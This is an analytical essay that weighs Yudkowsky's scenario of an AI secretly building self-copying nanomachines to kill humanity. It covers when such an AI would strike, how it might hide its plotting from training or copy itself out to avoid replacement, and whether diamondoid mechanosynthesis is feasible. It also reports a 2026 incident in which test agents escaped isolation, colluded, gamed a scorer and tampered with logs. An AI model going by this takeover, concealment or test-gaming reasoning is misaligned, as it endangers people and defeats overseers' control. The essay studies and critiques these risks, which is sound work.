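That answer makes the case for killing everyone at once depend on the weapon. Without machines already in place, a simultaneous attack would take extra time and materials and add risk, and the risk may be the biggest drawback. Each extra person the AI reaches in advance gives a doctor or laboratory another chance to notice something, so preparing to kill everyone at once makes the plan harder to keep secret.

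The invented numbers show how long an AI might delay its attack to make it simultaneous. Suppose that killing everyone over a week, instead of in a second, would add one chance in a million that somebody finds an effective response. The patient AI, which loses 4 parts in a trillion for each week of delay, should be willing to wait up to 250,000 weeks, or nearly 4,800 years, to remove that risk. The AI that fears a rival should wait no more than about ten minutes. Only an AI that loses almost nothing by waiting has a strong reason to kill everyone in the same second.

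Step 1 also has a gap, because killing every human would stop humans from building new rivals but would not remove rivals that already exist. It is also not obviously the easiest way to prevent a second superintelligence. An AI could instead take control of the chip factories and large data centres, which are far fewer than people. Yudkowsky can reply that survivors might rebuild, and that an AI that finds killing easy has no reason to accept even a small risk of that. But this reply again assumes that the AI already has the machines it would need. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations would also have to build its own industrial base before it could kill them and keep running.

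### An AI in a hurry

AI companies regularly replace their models. An AI whose developer plans to retire it next month, and whose successor might have different goals, has a lot to lose by waiting, however much or little it values distant galaxies. In the example, if each week of waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of replacement, the AI should strike at once and accept a 10 per cent chance of losing. An even weaker AI might have a 90 per cent chance of losing and try anyway, because it would otherwise certainly be replaced. Its attempt would probably be clumsy, and people would probably survive it.

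An AI's decision to strike would also depend on its attitude to risk. In the reading group's discussion, one commenter imagined the United States in 1945 being offered an even chance of world domination or destruction, and thought it would probably have refused. An AI that cared only about the average outcome, and that stood to gain everything it could ever reach in space, might accept. It would still prefer to wait for better odds if it lost little by waiting, but if its chance to act were running out, it might gamble when a cautious person would give up.

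Bostrom pointed out that an AI might let its developers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even fail in a way that misled the engineers who examined it into trusting the next version more. Such a slow plan only makes sense for an AI that cares about its goals and not about its own survival.

The plan would be harder to keep secret if there were several AIs. An AI with different goals from the plotters might do better by exposing them to its developers, and one that knew about the plot would have a reason to strike first. The plotters could try to bargain, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat. Copies of one model would find this easier than rival models would, because they may well share goals. None of this guarantees that anybody would warn people in time, but a scenario with several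 AIs has to assume that none of them would expose or disrupt the plan, an assumption that Yudkowsky's single-AI scenario doesn't need.

If an AI already controls the economy and the armed forces, it has much less need for surprise. Consensus-1, in *AI 2027*, can behave well for years because nobody can build a rival without its knowledge. It could also cause disaster more slowly. It might still kill everyone quickly, for convenience, but Yudkowsky's five steps would no longer explain why. His argument fits best in a fairly narrow period, when the AI is strong enough to kill everyone but not yet secure enough to ignore them.

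### Would there be a warning?

Yudkowsky described to Tallinn a sequence in which an AI first plots openly, because it has worked out that it could gain by taking over but hasn't realised that it should conceal this. He gave better than even odds that the two realisations would come in that order, perhaps with a large gap between them, and he never claimed that an AI would hide perfectly from the beginning. In the next phase, the AI hides and builds up its strength. It may then escape from its developers' control. After that it is nearly certain to win, but it waits to become more certain still before it acts.

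He also allowed that an AI might copy itself to the internet too early, by mistake or because it expected its developers to erase it and replace it with something it could not bargain with. People might then notice. He thought this somewhat unlikely, because an AI that had reached the internet safely would usually do best to keep hiding there. But he said his forecasts might be biased toward predictable steps leading to a predictable end, and that real events might start earlier and be more chaotic.

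He doubted that people would make good use of a warning. He expected developers to notice an AI's open plotting, train it until the signs disappeared, and congratulate themselves. He also compared an AI disaster to Covid-19, which had by then killed 600,000 Americans but, in his view, hadn't changed American institutions much. Christiano shares some of this pessimism. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'" and that the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone accepted the danger.

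Tallinn pressed Yudkowsky on how an AI would go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. Tallinn could picture a program that searches for good actions and takes into account how people will react to them, but found it much harder to picture one that disguises its own thinking from people who can inspect it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much harder to model, but suggested a simpler way it could happen. If developers penalise every bad thought they can detect, training may leave only the ones they can't detect, without any cunning on the system's part.

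On this account, good behaviour is no longer evidence of good intentions. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares the treacherous turn to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Critics of religion argue that some suffering looks pointless and so probably is. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Similarly, critics of Bostrom suggest testing an AI in a closed environment until it proves safe, and Bostrom answers that a clever enough AI would behave safely in order to pass the tests.

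Danaher thinks this leads to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. If an AI can also hide how clever it is, then existing systems might already be dangerous. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing Watson. One conclusion is that this is absurd, so Bostrom's idea needs revising and careful testing is still valuable. The other is to accept the idea, which means people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher is asking how likely a possibility has to be before it deserves this much weight, not rejecting AI risk.

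A simple calculation suggests a position between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before any tests an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and able to fake every test. If it passes them all, the second possibility is ruled out, and the chance that it is safe rises to 50 out of 60, or about 83 per cent. The tests are therefore worth doing, but more tests of the same kind can't raise the figure further, because a safe AI and one that can fake every test would give identical results. To learn more, researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to examine the AI's reasoning that the AI can't manipulate.

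### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models when they hacked their way out. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days in total on its premises to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

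Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board while taking a test of hacking skill, each supposedly in its own isolated environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs.

People who expect warnings can cite almost every part of this as evidence. These agents were nowhere near strong enough to defeat humanity, yet they misbehaved on a large scale and in public instead of waiting for better odds. They also left written messages that investigators could read afterwards. Not all of them took part. The LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* cites the case of one agent that declined because it had concluded that another agent's actions were malicious. If AI systems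 generally attempt more than they can get away with, developers will see many failed attempts before a successful one.

People who expect a treacherous turn can cite the same events. The agents tried to hide some of what they were doing, and a more capable system might succeed where they failed. They worked together even though each was supposed to be isolated, and the one that refused didn't stop the rest. The hack went on for several days during a test that OpenAI itself was running. Yudkowsky's sequence allows for an early phase of open misbehaviour, so the incident doesn't contradict him.

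Both sides can cite the incident as support because both expected something like it, at least as a possibility. It does count against the simpler view that AI systems will give no sign of trouble before they kill everyone. But the break-in was a sign that AI agents can be dangerous, not a warning of a particular attack, which a sudden strike would be designed to avoid giving. The agents also seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than planning to take over the world, so their impatience is weak evidence of how an AI with a distant goal would behave.

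The evidence is also limited. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, but a commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for giving them access on restrictive terms. The two sides disagree about the incidents that developers have failed to notice, which nobody can count.

Further investigation could better distinguish the two views. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the AI evaluation organisation where two of the three researchers work, thinks an inquiry should establish whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's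 fixes address that cause. A year without further incidents would be good news if OpenAI can show that its fixes do so. But Yudkowsky would also predict such a year if OpenAI has only trained its models until the bad behaviour stopped appearing.

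## Could the imagined self-copying machines exist?

Bacteria are already self-copying machines of a kind. They copy themselves from materials around them, and a common gut species can do so in about 20 minutes when food is plentiful. The sudden-strike scenario requires machines that are tougher and more controllable than bacteria, able to spread everywhere and then kill everyone at a set time. Drexler thought physics allowed far better machines than cells, and chemists have argued with him about it for decades.

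### Drexler's proposal

Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until the right parts meet. Drexler wanted to position the parts directly, through a process called mechanosynthesis. A tool carrying a few atoms would press them against a chosen spot on a workpiece until they bonded, then pull away and collect more. Repeating this enough times would turn the workpiece into a gear, a bearing or an arm, with every atom in its intended place.

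The tool has to be stiff because heat keeps every molecule shaking. If it behaves like a simple spring, its tip typically strays by the square root of kT/s, where T is the temperature above absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy) and s is the tool's stiffness. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A tool with a hundredth of that stiffness strays by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom. This is why the designs call for diamondoid, in the loose sense.

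Drexler made the technical case in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Two of his followers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, later started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers who hoped to build what he had described. They wanted a desktop factory that would turn a simple gas such as propane into diamondoid products, using millions of tiny assembly lines working in parallel. Because the factory would also be made of diamondoid parts, it could make another factory.

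Copying matters because atoms are so small that a single tool would build too slowly. The medical robots that the Nanofactory Collaboration imagines would be about a thousandth of a millimetre across and contain many billions of atoms. A tool that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second would take about 32 years to place two billion atoms. Drexler's estimate that a replicator could copy itself in a thousand seconds depends on his assumption that it had about a billion atoms and handled a million of them every second.

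A working factory of this kind would not prove that the replicator in "AGI Ruin" is possible. The factory would need an outside supply of gas, electricity and cooling, and its designers usually assume that the atoms are placed in a near-perfect vacuum. A machine that runs on air and sunlight and hides in the bloodstream would have to meet all of these needs itself, in a space smaller than a cell.

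### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley made two objections, which he considered fundamental. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. When two atoms join in a chemical reaction, perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms also shift and pull. A robot would need a dozen fingers to control them all, and the fingers would not fit into the space because they are made of atoms themselves. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, that the fingers would bond to the atom they were carrying and be unable to let it go.

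Drexler and several colleagues replied that year that nobody had proposed such fingers. They argued that a tool needs to hold only one reactive piece, because the solid structures on either side keep most of the other atoms in place. They also pointed out that the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, positions and joins molecules without fingers.

In December 2003, the magazine Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley agreed that ribosomes and enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) do precise chemistry. But they work in water, he said, so a machine that relied on them could make only the sorts of things that living creatures make. Without something like an enzyme, he thought, a robot could not get two molecules to react as intended just by pushing them together. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning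 arms, not enzymes or roaming swarms of robots, and he saw nothing in physics to forbid it.

Smalley's first objection was weak because it attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. His second is stronger, because any tool that carries atoms has to grip them firmly enough to move them but loosely enough to release them. Whether a tool can do both depends on the strengths of particular bonds, which neither man could settle by argument. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes the underlying question as whether physics and chemistry permit reliable mechanical control of reactions, particularly outside the watery conditions in which enzymes control the reactions of life.

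In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea for Congress. It knew of no verifiable experiments that would let anyone reliably predict whether such manufacturing would work, and it recommended doing such experiments.

### Ten months on diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration worked mostly with computer simulations. In his 2023 investigation, titotal examined one he considered representative, in which a tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then be removed. He compared this to laying a brick by gluing it to one's hand, gluing it to the wall, and then ripping the hand away.

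The tool was a cluster of diamond-like cages with two germanium or silicon atoms at the corners, holding the carbon pair. Touching the pair to the surface released about 3 electronvolts, so the bond formed easily. An electronvolt is a unit of energy for single atoms, and breaking one strong bond takes about five. Pulling the tool away without the pair meant overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. The pull could supply that energy, but taking the pair back off the surface needed less. The simulated trials showed a specific case of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem, with the germanium tool failing to leave the pair behind four times out of five and the silicon tool failing every time.

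The researchers thought one success in five was good enough for a proof of concept. A later paper claimed that in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool placed the pair every time. titotal thought this unlikely, because the system would always end up in the less favourable state, but he said he didn't know enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to judge. The original study had also found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, and that one could tear hydrogen atoms off another and become useless.

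Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only team in the collaboration that did experiments. He had joined after criticising the idea in a 2004 debate, and had called even the simplest proposed reaction "practically near-impossible". His group began in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of its surface.

Diamond was difficult to work with for practical reasons. Researchers see and move single atoms using a microscope with an extremely fine tip. On silicon, they can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms on its end. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to repair the tip on a piece of metal and then bring it back. Flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare. Moriarty's group switched to silicon and built a mechanical switch that the tip could flip, which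 was an achievement but didn't involve placing any atoms.

The collaboration had hoped to assemble complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, it faded out in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond. He judged the field "fairly dead" and guessed nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate, though he said a new technique might revive the research. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet used such a microscope to assemble even a basic three-dimensional structure.

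### Carbon pairs on silicon

Some of the same people had meanwhile continued their work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The Canadian Bank Note Company formed it from a firm called Nanofactory Corporation, which it bought in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. For years the researchers filed patents instead of publishing papers. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), by one of the company's scientists, dates the first experimental paper to August 2025. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the three main papers that followed.

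The first of the three came from Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The company's version reverses this by moving a broad, flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, each of which acts in turn as the tip. Chemists make these molecular tools in bulk, so they all have the same structure, which is hard to achieve with metal tips. Each tool's core is a diamondoid in the strict sense, a small carbon cage, with a germanium atom at the top in the main version.

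With this equipment, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report doing what the old simulations had attempted, but on silicon. They covered the chip with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive spot. They lined this spot up with a tool holding a carbon pair, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres, about a third of the distance between atoms in diamond. They took an image after each step to check for changes. When a bond had formed and they drew the chip back, the carbon pair usually detached from the tool and folded down onto the silicon.

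| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair to one of them, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Do the same to the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

They also drew an X from nine carbon pairs. Adding carbon to carbon already in place matters more, because repeated additions could build structures upward from the surface as well as across it.

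Smalley had said that simply pushing molecules together could not produce precise chemistry. In these experiments the researchers did little more than push and pull along one line, and they usually got the result they wanted, though they had to choose the tool and prepare the surface carefully. In the companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the same tool left its carbon behind on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead. A tool with carbon in place of the germanium atom and slightly shorter legs removed silicon in all 163 attempts and never left its carbon behind. Chemists therefore seem able to adjust stickiness in either direction, at least on this surface.

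Bond strengths alone would not have shown where the carbon would end up. Cowie and colleagues calculated nearly equal strengths for the carbon's bonds to the tool (5.200 electronvolts) and to the surface (5.139), but in practice the bond to the tool nearly always broke first. Their fuller simulation, which followed the tool as it approached and drew back, agreed with the experiment and showed the carbon pair moving to the silicon. Moriarty's group never got far enough with diamond to test the simulations there.

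These results are very far from a replicator. If each step succeeds independently at the rates in the table, the four-step sequence works about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, ten steps would all succeed about half the time, and a hundred steps less than once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance of making a billion placements without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in 1.4 billion tries. A machine that could find and repair its errors would need less accuracy, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

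The tools also don't refill themselves. After each one delivers its single carbon pair, the researchers move on to a fresh molecule. Cowie and colleagues worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where a tool strays only about a ninth as far as it would at room temperature. The silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 degrees above absolute zero (about −196°C). Nobody in these studies built a moving part or placed carbon on diamond.

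One reason for caution about the results is that all the researchers work or have worked for the company, which has patents pending and wants to sell the technology. The company treats the data behind Blue and colleagues' study as proprietary, though academics can request access. According to Future Timeline (2026), the carbon-placing paper had not yet been peer reviewed and applications remained a distant goal. If other laboratories confirm the findings, titotal's description of the field as nearly dead is out of date, but his view that researchers have "barely gotten to step 1" still seems about right.

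### Is flesh weaker than diamond?

Replying to titotal's investigation, Yudkowsky said that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because he had found that the word "diamondoid" made people worry that no one knew how to build diamond atom by atom, but the new phrase started another argument.

For about fifteen years, Yudkowsky told audiences that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, which he likened to static cling, while engineered machines could be much stronger by using covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Breaking a mole of covalent bonds (about 600 billion trillion of them) typically takes hundreds of kilojoules, compared with around 10 for hydrogen bonds and roughly 0.4 to 4 for van der Waals forces.

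In a second essay, titotal objected that this was false. A protein is a long chain, and covalent bonds join its links. Hydrogen bonds and other forces hold the folded chain in shape, and in some proteins extra covalent bonds help. Ordinary bacteria are therefore full of covalent bonds, so calling an imaginary machine a "covalently bonded" bacterium doesn't distinguish it from a real one.

Yudkowsky answered that he had been talking about the weakest points, just as a frame of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. The comparison has some basis, because keeping a typical protein folded takes about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole, less than the energy of a single covalent bond. It fits bone badly, as he conceded, because the bonds in bone mineral are strong and bone breaks mainly along internal faults.

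The weakest-link rule also has exceptions. An organic chemist who checked titotal's essay pointed out that many weak bonds acting together can be stronger than a single strong bond. In Kevlar, for example, a single long strand snaps before it can be pulled free. Strength is also different from toughness, or resistance to cracking. On one measure of toughness that a commenter looked up, ordinary single-crystal diamond scores about 2 and bone 2 to 4, though specially engineered diamond reaches about 27. A physicist in the same discussion guessed that the best possible carbon composite would outperform biological materials by less than a factor of ten, a much smaller advantage than the hundredfold difference in bond strength suggests.

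Titotal is right about the wording, and he offered a version he would accept, in which folded proteins contain some weak links and a diamond-like machine could be built without any. With that wording, the two agree about a good deal. Both think such a machine would be stronger than a cell if it worked, and neither thinks evolution has found the best possible design.

Yudkowsky's more important argument is that evolution might have missed a better design because it works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other, so evolution rarely produces either. He knew of only three cases of freely rotating wheels in living things, one of them in the motor that drives a bacterium's tail. Stronger bones would likewise do an animal little good if its muscles tore first. An engineer can change several parts at once and so reach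 designs that evolution can't.

This is a good reason not to treat the absence of diamond creatures as proof that they are impossible. It isn't evidence that they are possible, since evolution would also have failed to produce them if they didn't work. Weak bonds may also serve a purpose. An enzyme binds a molecule, bends around it and releases it, which the simulated diamond tools had difficulty doing. Cells can also break a damaged protein into its parts and reuse them, whereas a damaged piece of diamond would have to come apart atom by atom.

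The scenario needs a strong machine that can also copy itself, and a better shell doesn't provide that. In a comment on titotal's investigation, Muireall argued that the main advantage claimed for diamondoid parts is that they are stiff enough to do the same thing every time. Without that stiffness, designers would have to deal with drifting molecules and steps that sometimes fail, and add other machines for repair and recycling. The result would be much more like a cell, and might be no easier to design.

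### Are cells already near the limit?

In 2023 a blogger with a background in chemistry argued that this would happen to any attempt to build a better microscopic replicator, because living cells are already close to several physical limits. In the blogger's view, a tiny metal machine would corrode quickly and struggle to find enough metal to copy itself. A shortage of iron, even though it is a common metal, often limits the growth of algae. A dry machine would seize up, because parts this small cling together unless there is liquid between them. A machine with a vacuum inside would leak whenever it took in material, and restoring the vacuum would use too much energy.

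That leaves a machine full of water. To control reactions in water at ordinary temperatures, the argument goes, it needs flexible molecules that can grip and release, something like enzymes. These shake too much for a rigid arm to aim them. Making diamond requires ingredients reactive enough to destroy the enzymes, and a machine with a diamond shell could not take the shell apart to divide. If the machine needs water, enzymes and a way of making them, it is already a cell, and mechanical arms would add very little.

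The blogger argued against the idea of grey goo and of the engineered replicators people imagine in its place. The blogger didn't claim that cells are perfect, or that a superintelligence would have no other way to kill most people.

Readers objected that the argument changes only one feature of a cell at a time. A machine that ran on electricity or moving rods, for example, could bring power through a sealed wall without letting molecules in, which might make a vacuum easier to maintain. Yudkowsky's point about wheels and bearings applies here too, since several changes might work together even if each would fail alone. Another reader noted that the simulated tools for placing carbon look nothing like enzymes, and complained that a long list of brief technical points is hard for non-experts to check. A third thought the argument used the wrong standard, because a dry machine that copied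 itself more slowly than bacteria could still be worth building if it made things that bacteria can't, and an engineer could use both.

The 2026 experiments weaken one step of the argument. The blogger had claimed that a rigid arm can't detect whether a reaction has happened unless it has a flexible, enzyme-like tip. Cowie and colleagues could tell, because the image changed when the tool lost its carbon. But they needed a vacuum, extreme cold and a laboratory microscope. Their results make Drexler's factory look somewhat more plausible, but the problems of working in warm, wet, dirty surroundings remain. A replicator that spread through the air and into people's bodies would face all of those problems, and shortages of energy and raw materials would also limit how fast it could multiply.

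### Guesses about what is possible

In the comments on titotal's investigation, he and Kokotajlo gave percentages for what might be possible in principle, regardless of how long it would take.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| A better replicator than existing life is possible in some material | 95% | Over 95% |

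These are guesses, and neither man calculated them. Kokotajlo admitted to making up another figure in the same discussion and suspected titotal of doing the same, while titotal called his own answers the guesses of someone who doesn't do experiments.

Kokotajlo and titotal agree less in the second row than it appears. Kokotajlo had in mind a programmable factory "dramatically more impressive" than ordinary living things. But titotal accepted only that something self-copying could be more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and he said he had no idea how much more. A slightly improved bacterium would fit the claim he accepted but fall short of what Kokotajlo meant.

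The gap in the first row is harder to close. According to titotal, a diamondoid factory needs a long series of steps, and a single impossible one would ruin it. If there were ten such steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being possible, the whole series would have about an 11 per cent chance, compared with about 82 per cent if each step had a 98 per cent chance. The two men could therefore give fairly similar odds for each step and still differ as much as they do overall. Kokotajlo can reply that engineers who find one step impossible may find a way round it.

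Both men agreed that if a diamondoid factory is possible at all, a galaxy-wide civilisation of superintelligences could almost certainly build one within a million years. That is only weak evidence that a secret project on Earth could build one. Kokotajlo gave much lower odds that an AI would actually use diamondoid, because he thought some other material would probably be good enough and much easier to work with.

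They made these guesses in 2023, before anyone had published the silicon results. Two of titotal's reasons for doubt were that tools might stick to each other or pick up stray hydrogen. In Cowie and colleagues' experiments, the tools stood apart on a surface, where they couldn't meet, and they took hydrogen by mistake in only 9 of 351 attempts. These results give him reason to raise his estimate for diamondoid a little, though a few carbon atoms on very cold silicon are weak evidence about a whole factory. Neither man gave a figure for the machine in "AGI Ruin", which would also have to feed itself from the air and survive outdoors and inside people.

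## Could an AI design and build them quickly and in secret?

Even if self-copying machines of this kind are physically possible, an AI would still have to find a design that works and get somebody or something to build it. In the sudden-strike scenario, it has to do both before anyone notices. How long that takes depends mostly on how many experiments it needs. A fast enough AI might do a century's worth of theory in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait two days for a crystal to grow or three weeks for a part to arrive.

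### How much can a mind learn from very little?

Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would need few experiments in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern that encodes a message. About four million bits arrive over a month and a half, and they seem to form a picture of a place with different physics. The next picture comes ten years later. By studying each picture for a decade, scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humans eventually get onto their internet and trick one of them into making the first nanomachines, three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years, after the first conversation.

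In real life, people would be in the position of the senders. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very wastefully. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But that limit is high, since the answers to a thousand perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could pick out one possibility from about 10<sup>301</sup>.

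Most data is far from perfectly chosen, and Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), titotal attacked the story on this point. Once a viewer has worked out that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. The video also wouldn't reveal that masses attract each other. Gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, which doesn't affect his point), and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a pull, Henry Cavendish needed a deliberate experiment with a massive ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

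Some readers thought titotal had misread the passage, because Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider relativity as one hypothesis. One reader suggested that a superintelligence might find relativity as simple as Newton's theory. titotal agreed that no real AI would have so little information.

A real AI could read a physics textbook, so the apple example settles very little. It would need to know how particular molecular parts grip, slip and wear out, and the internet may or may not contain enough clues to work that out. If nobody has measured a property, and nothing on record depends on it closely enough to reveal it, reading faster won't help. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story read the senders' physics papers and rely on experiments the senders had already run, though they learn more from those experiments than the senders did.

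### The argument from AlphaFold

Yudkowsky's plan begins with folded proteins. When he first described it, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes proteins fold into without enormous computers. In 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts many of these shapes about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky says he hears the objection less often now.

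Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold again in 2023, in reply to the LessWrong user dankrad, who had posted *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. He recalled that in 2008 he had considered protein folding the hardest step in the plan, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could handle special cases, proteins it had chosen because they fold predictably. AlphaFold 2, a program far short of AGI, then solved a much more general problem. Yudkowsky told dankrad that dankrad's style of thinking would have implied that AlphaFold 2 was impossible.

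It's a fair warning to anyone who assumes that a problem nobody can solve today will stay unsolved. But Yudkowsky's way of thinking in 1999 also led him to wrongly expect molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

AlphaFold 2 also relied on experiments, since it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out in laboratories over about half a century. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he describes AlphaFold 2 as applying brute statistical force to a database. Nobody has a comparable database of diamond-like gears and grippers. AlphaFold is good evidence that an AI can save people a huge number of further experiments in a field where they have already done a huge number, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a field where they have barely started.

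AlphaFold 2 also does less than the plan requires. It predicts a protein's folded shape, with a confidence score for each part, and commenters on dankrad's post pointed out that it does worse on some features, such as long loops. They also complained that it couldn't predict how proteins behave together, a gap that AlphaFold 3 (2024) partly addresses by predicting how proteins fit together with each other and with other molecules. Predicting a shape is still not enough to design a working machine. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI models can't yet fully capture how a designed protein moves, or the whole range of shapes it takes inside a cell. The report calls these problems "not insurmountable", but it treats designing a protein as relatively simple compared with designing something that replicates.

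Proteins are only the first step, because the protein machines then have to build tougher machines. titotal doubts they would be much use for this. If diamond-like tools tend to stick together, he asks, how would a wobbly biological robot prevent that better than a microscope under precise computer control?

### Could simulation replace the laboratory?

An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that has a good chance of working the first time, because manufacturers have already measured how every chip on it behaves, as dankrad points out in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*. No such measurements exist for the parts of nanomachines, so an AI would need good laboratories to make prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

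The amount of calculation would make it hard for the AI to replace its experiments with simulations, even though physicists already know the laws that govern atoms. Electrons affect one another, so an exact description needs a number for every possible combination of their positions. If a simulation allows each electron ten positions in each of three directions, there are 1,000 positions for one electron, a million combinations for two, and so on. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing those electrons would take 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

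Physicists use approximations instead, but titotal warns that these don't scale particularly well either. The most popular one, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each region rather than every combination of their positions. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if 100 electrons take a minute, 10,000 take about two years on the same computer. If a more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and its computing time grows with the fourth power, 10,000 electrons would take about 19,000 years. Drexler's replicator is far larger than these examples, with about a billion atoms.

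A sensible designer wouldn't simulate the whole thing this way, though. One of dankrad's commenters observed that circuit designers simulate a transistor in detail once, then treat it as a part with known behaviour instead of calculating the path of every electron. An AI could do the same with a few molecular parts, and check its faster methods against slower, more accurate ones and against measurements already on the internet. Another commenter argued that a design can be robust to details its designer doesn't know, as when engineers make a bridge much stronger than it needs to be. That commenter also thought people depend so heavily on experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes, which a superintelligence might avoid.

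The two sides seem closer here than their tone suggests, but the remaining gap is important. Chip designers trust their model of a transistor because people have built and measured a great many transistors. The second commenter quoted Drexler making much the same point, that engineers don't calculate the strength of a particular grade of steel but look it up or pull a sample until it breaks. An AI with better approximations might need to break far fewer samples, but somebody still has to supply the first measurements.

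The 2026 carbon-placing experiments on silicon give a little support to each side. The fuller simulation matched the results, so good simulations can work for one reaction in a vacuum close to absolute zero. A machine in warm blood, with water and proteins constantly hitting it, is far harder to simulate. The experiments also started to supply the measured parts that dankrad said were missing.

An AI might try to make up for poor predictions by testing thousands of designs at once. If each of 10,000 designs had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But the designs would probably share assumptions. If the AI is wrong about how its parts behave in water, all 10,000 could fail for the same reason, and it would need to observe the failures to find out why. In MIRI's version of his essay, Yudkowsky grants that failed attempts to build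 nanotechnology are expensive. He argues that an AI can't learn the task by failing a million times, so it must be able to apply what it has learned from other tasks.

### Human laboratories or robotic ones

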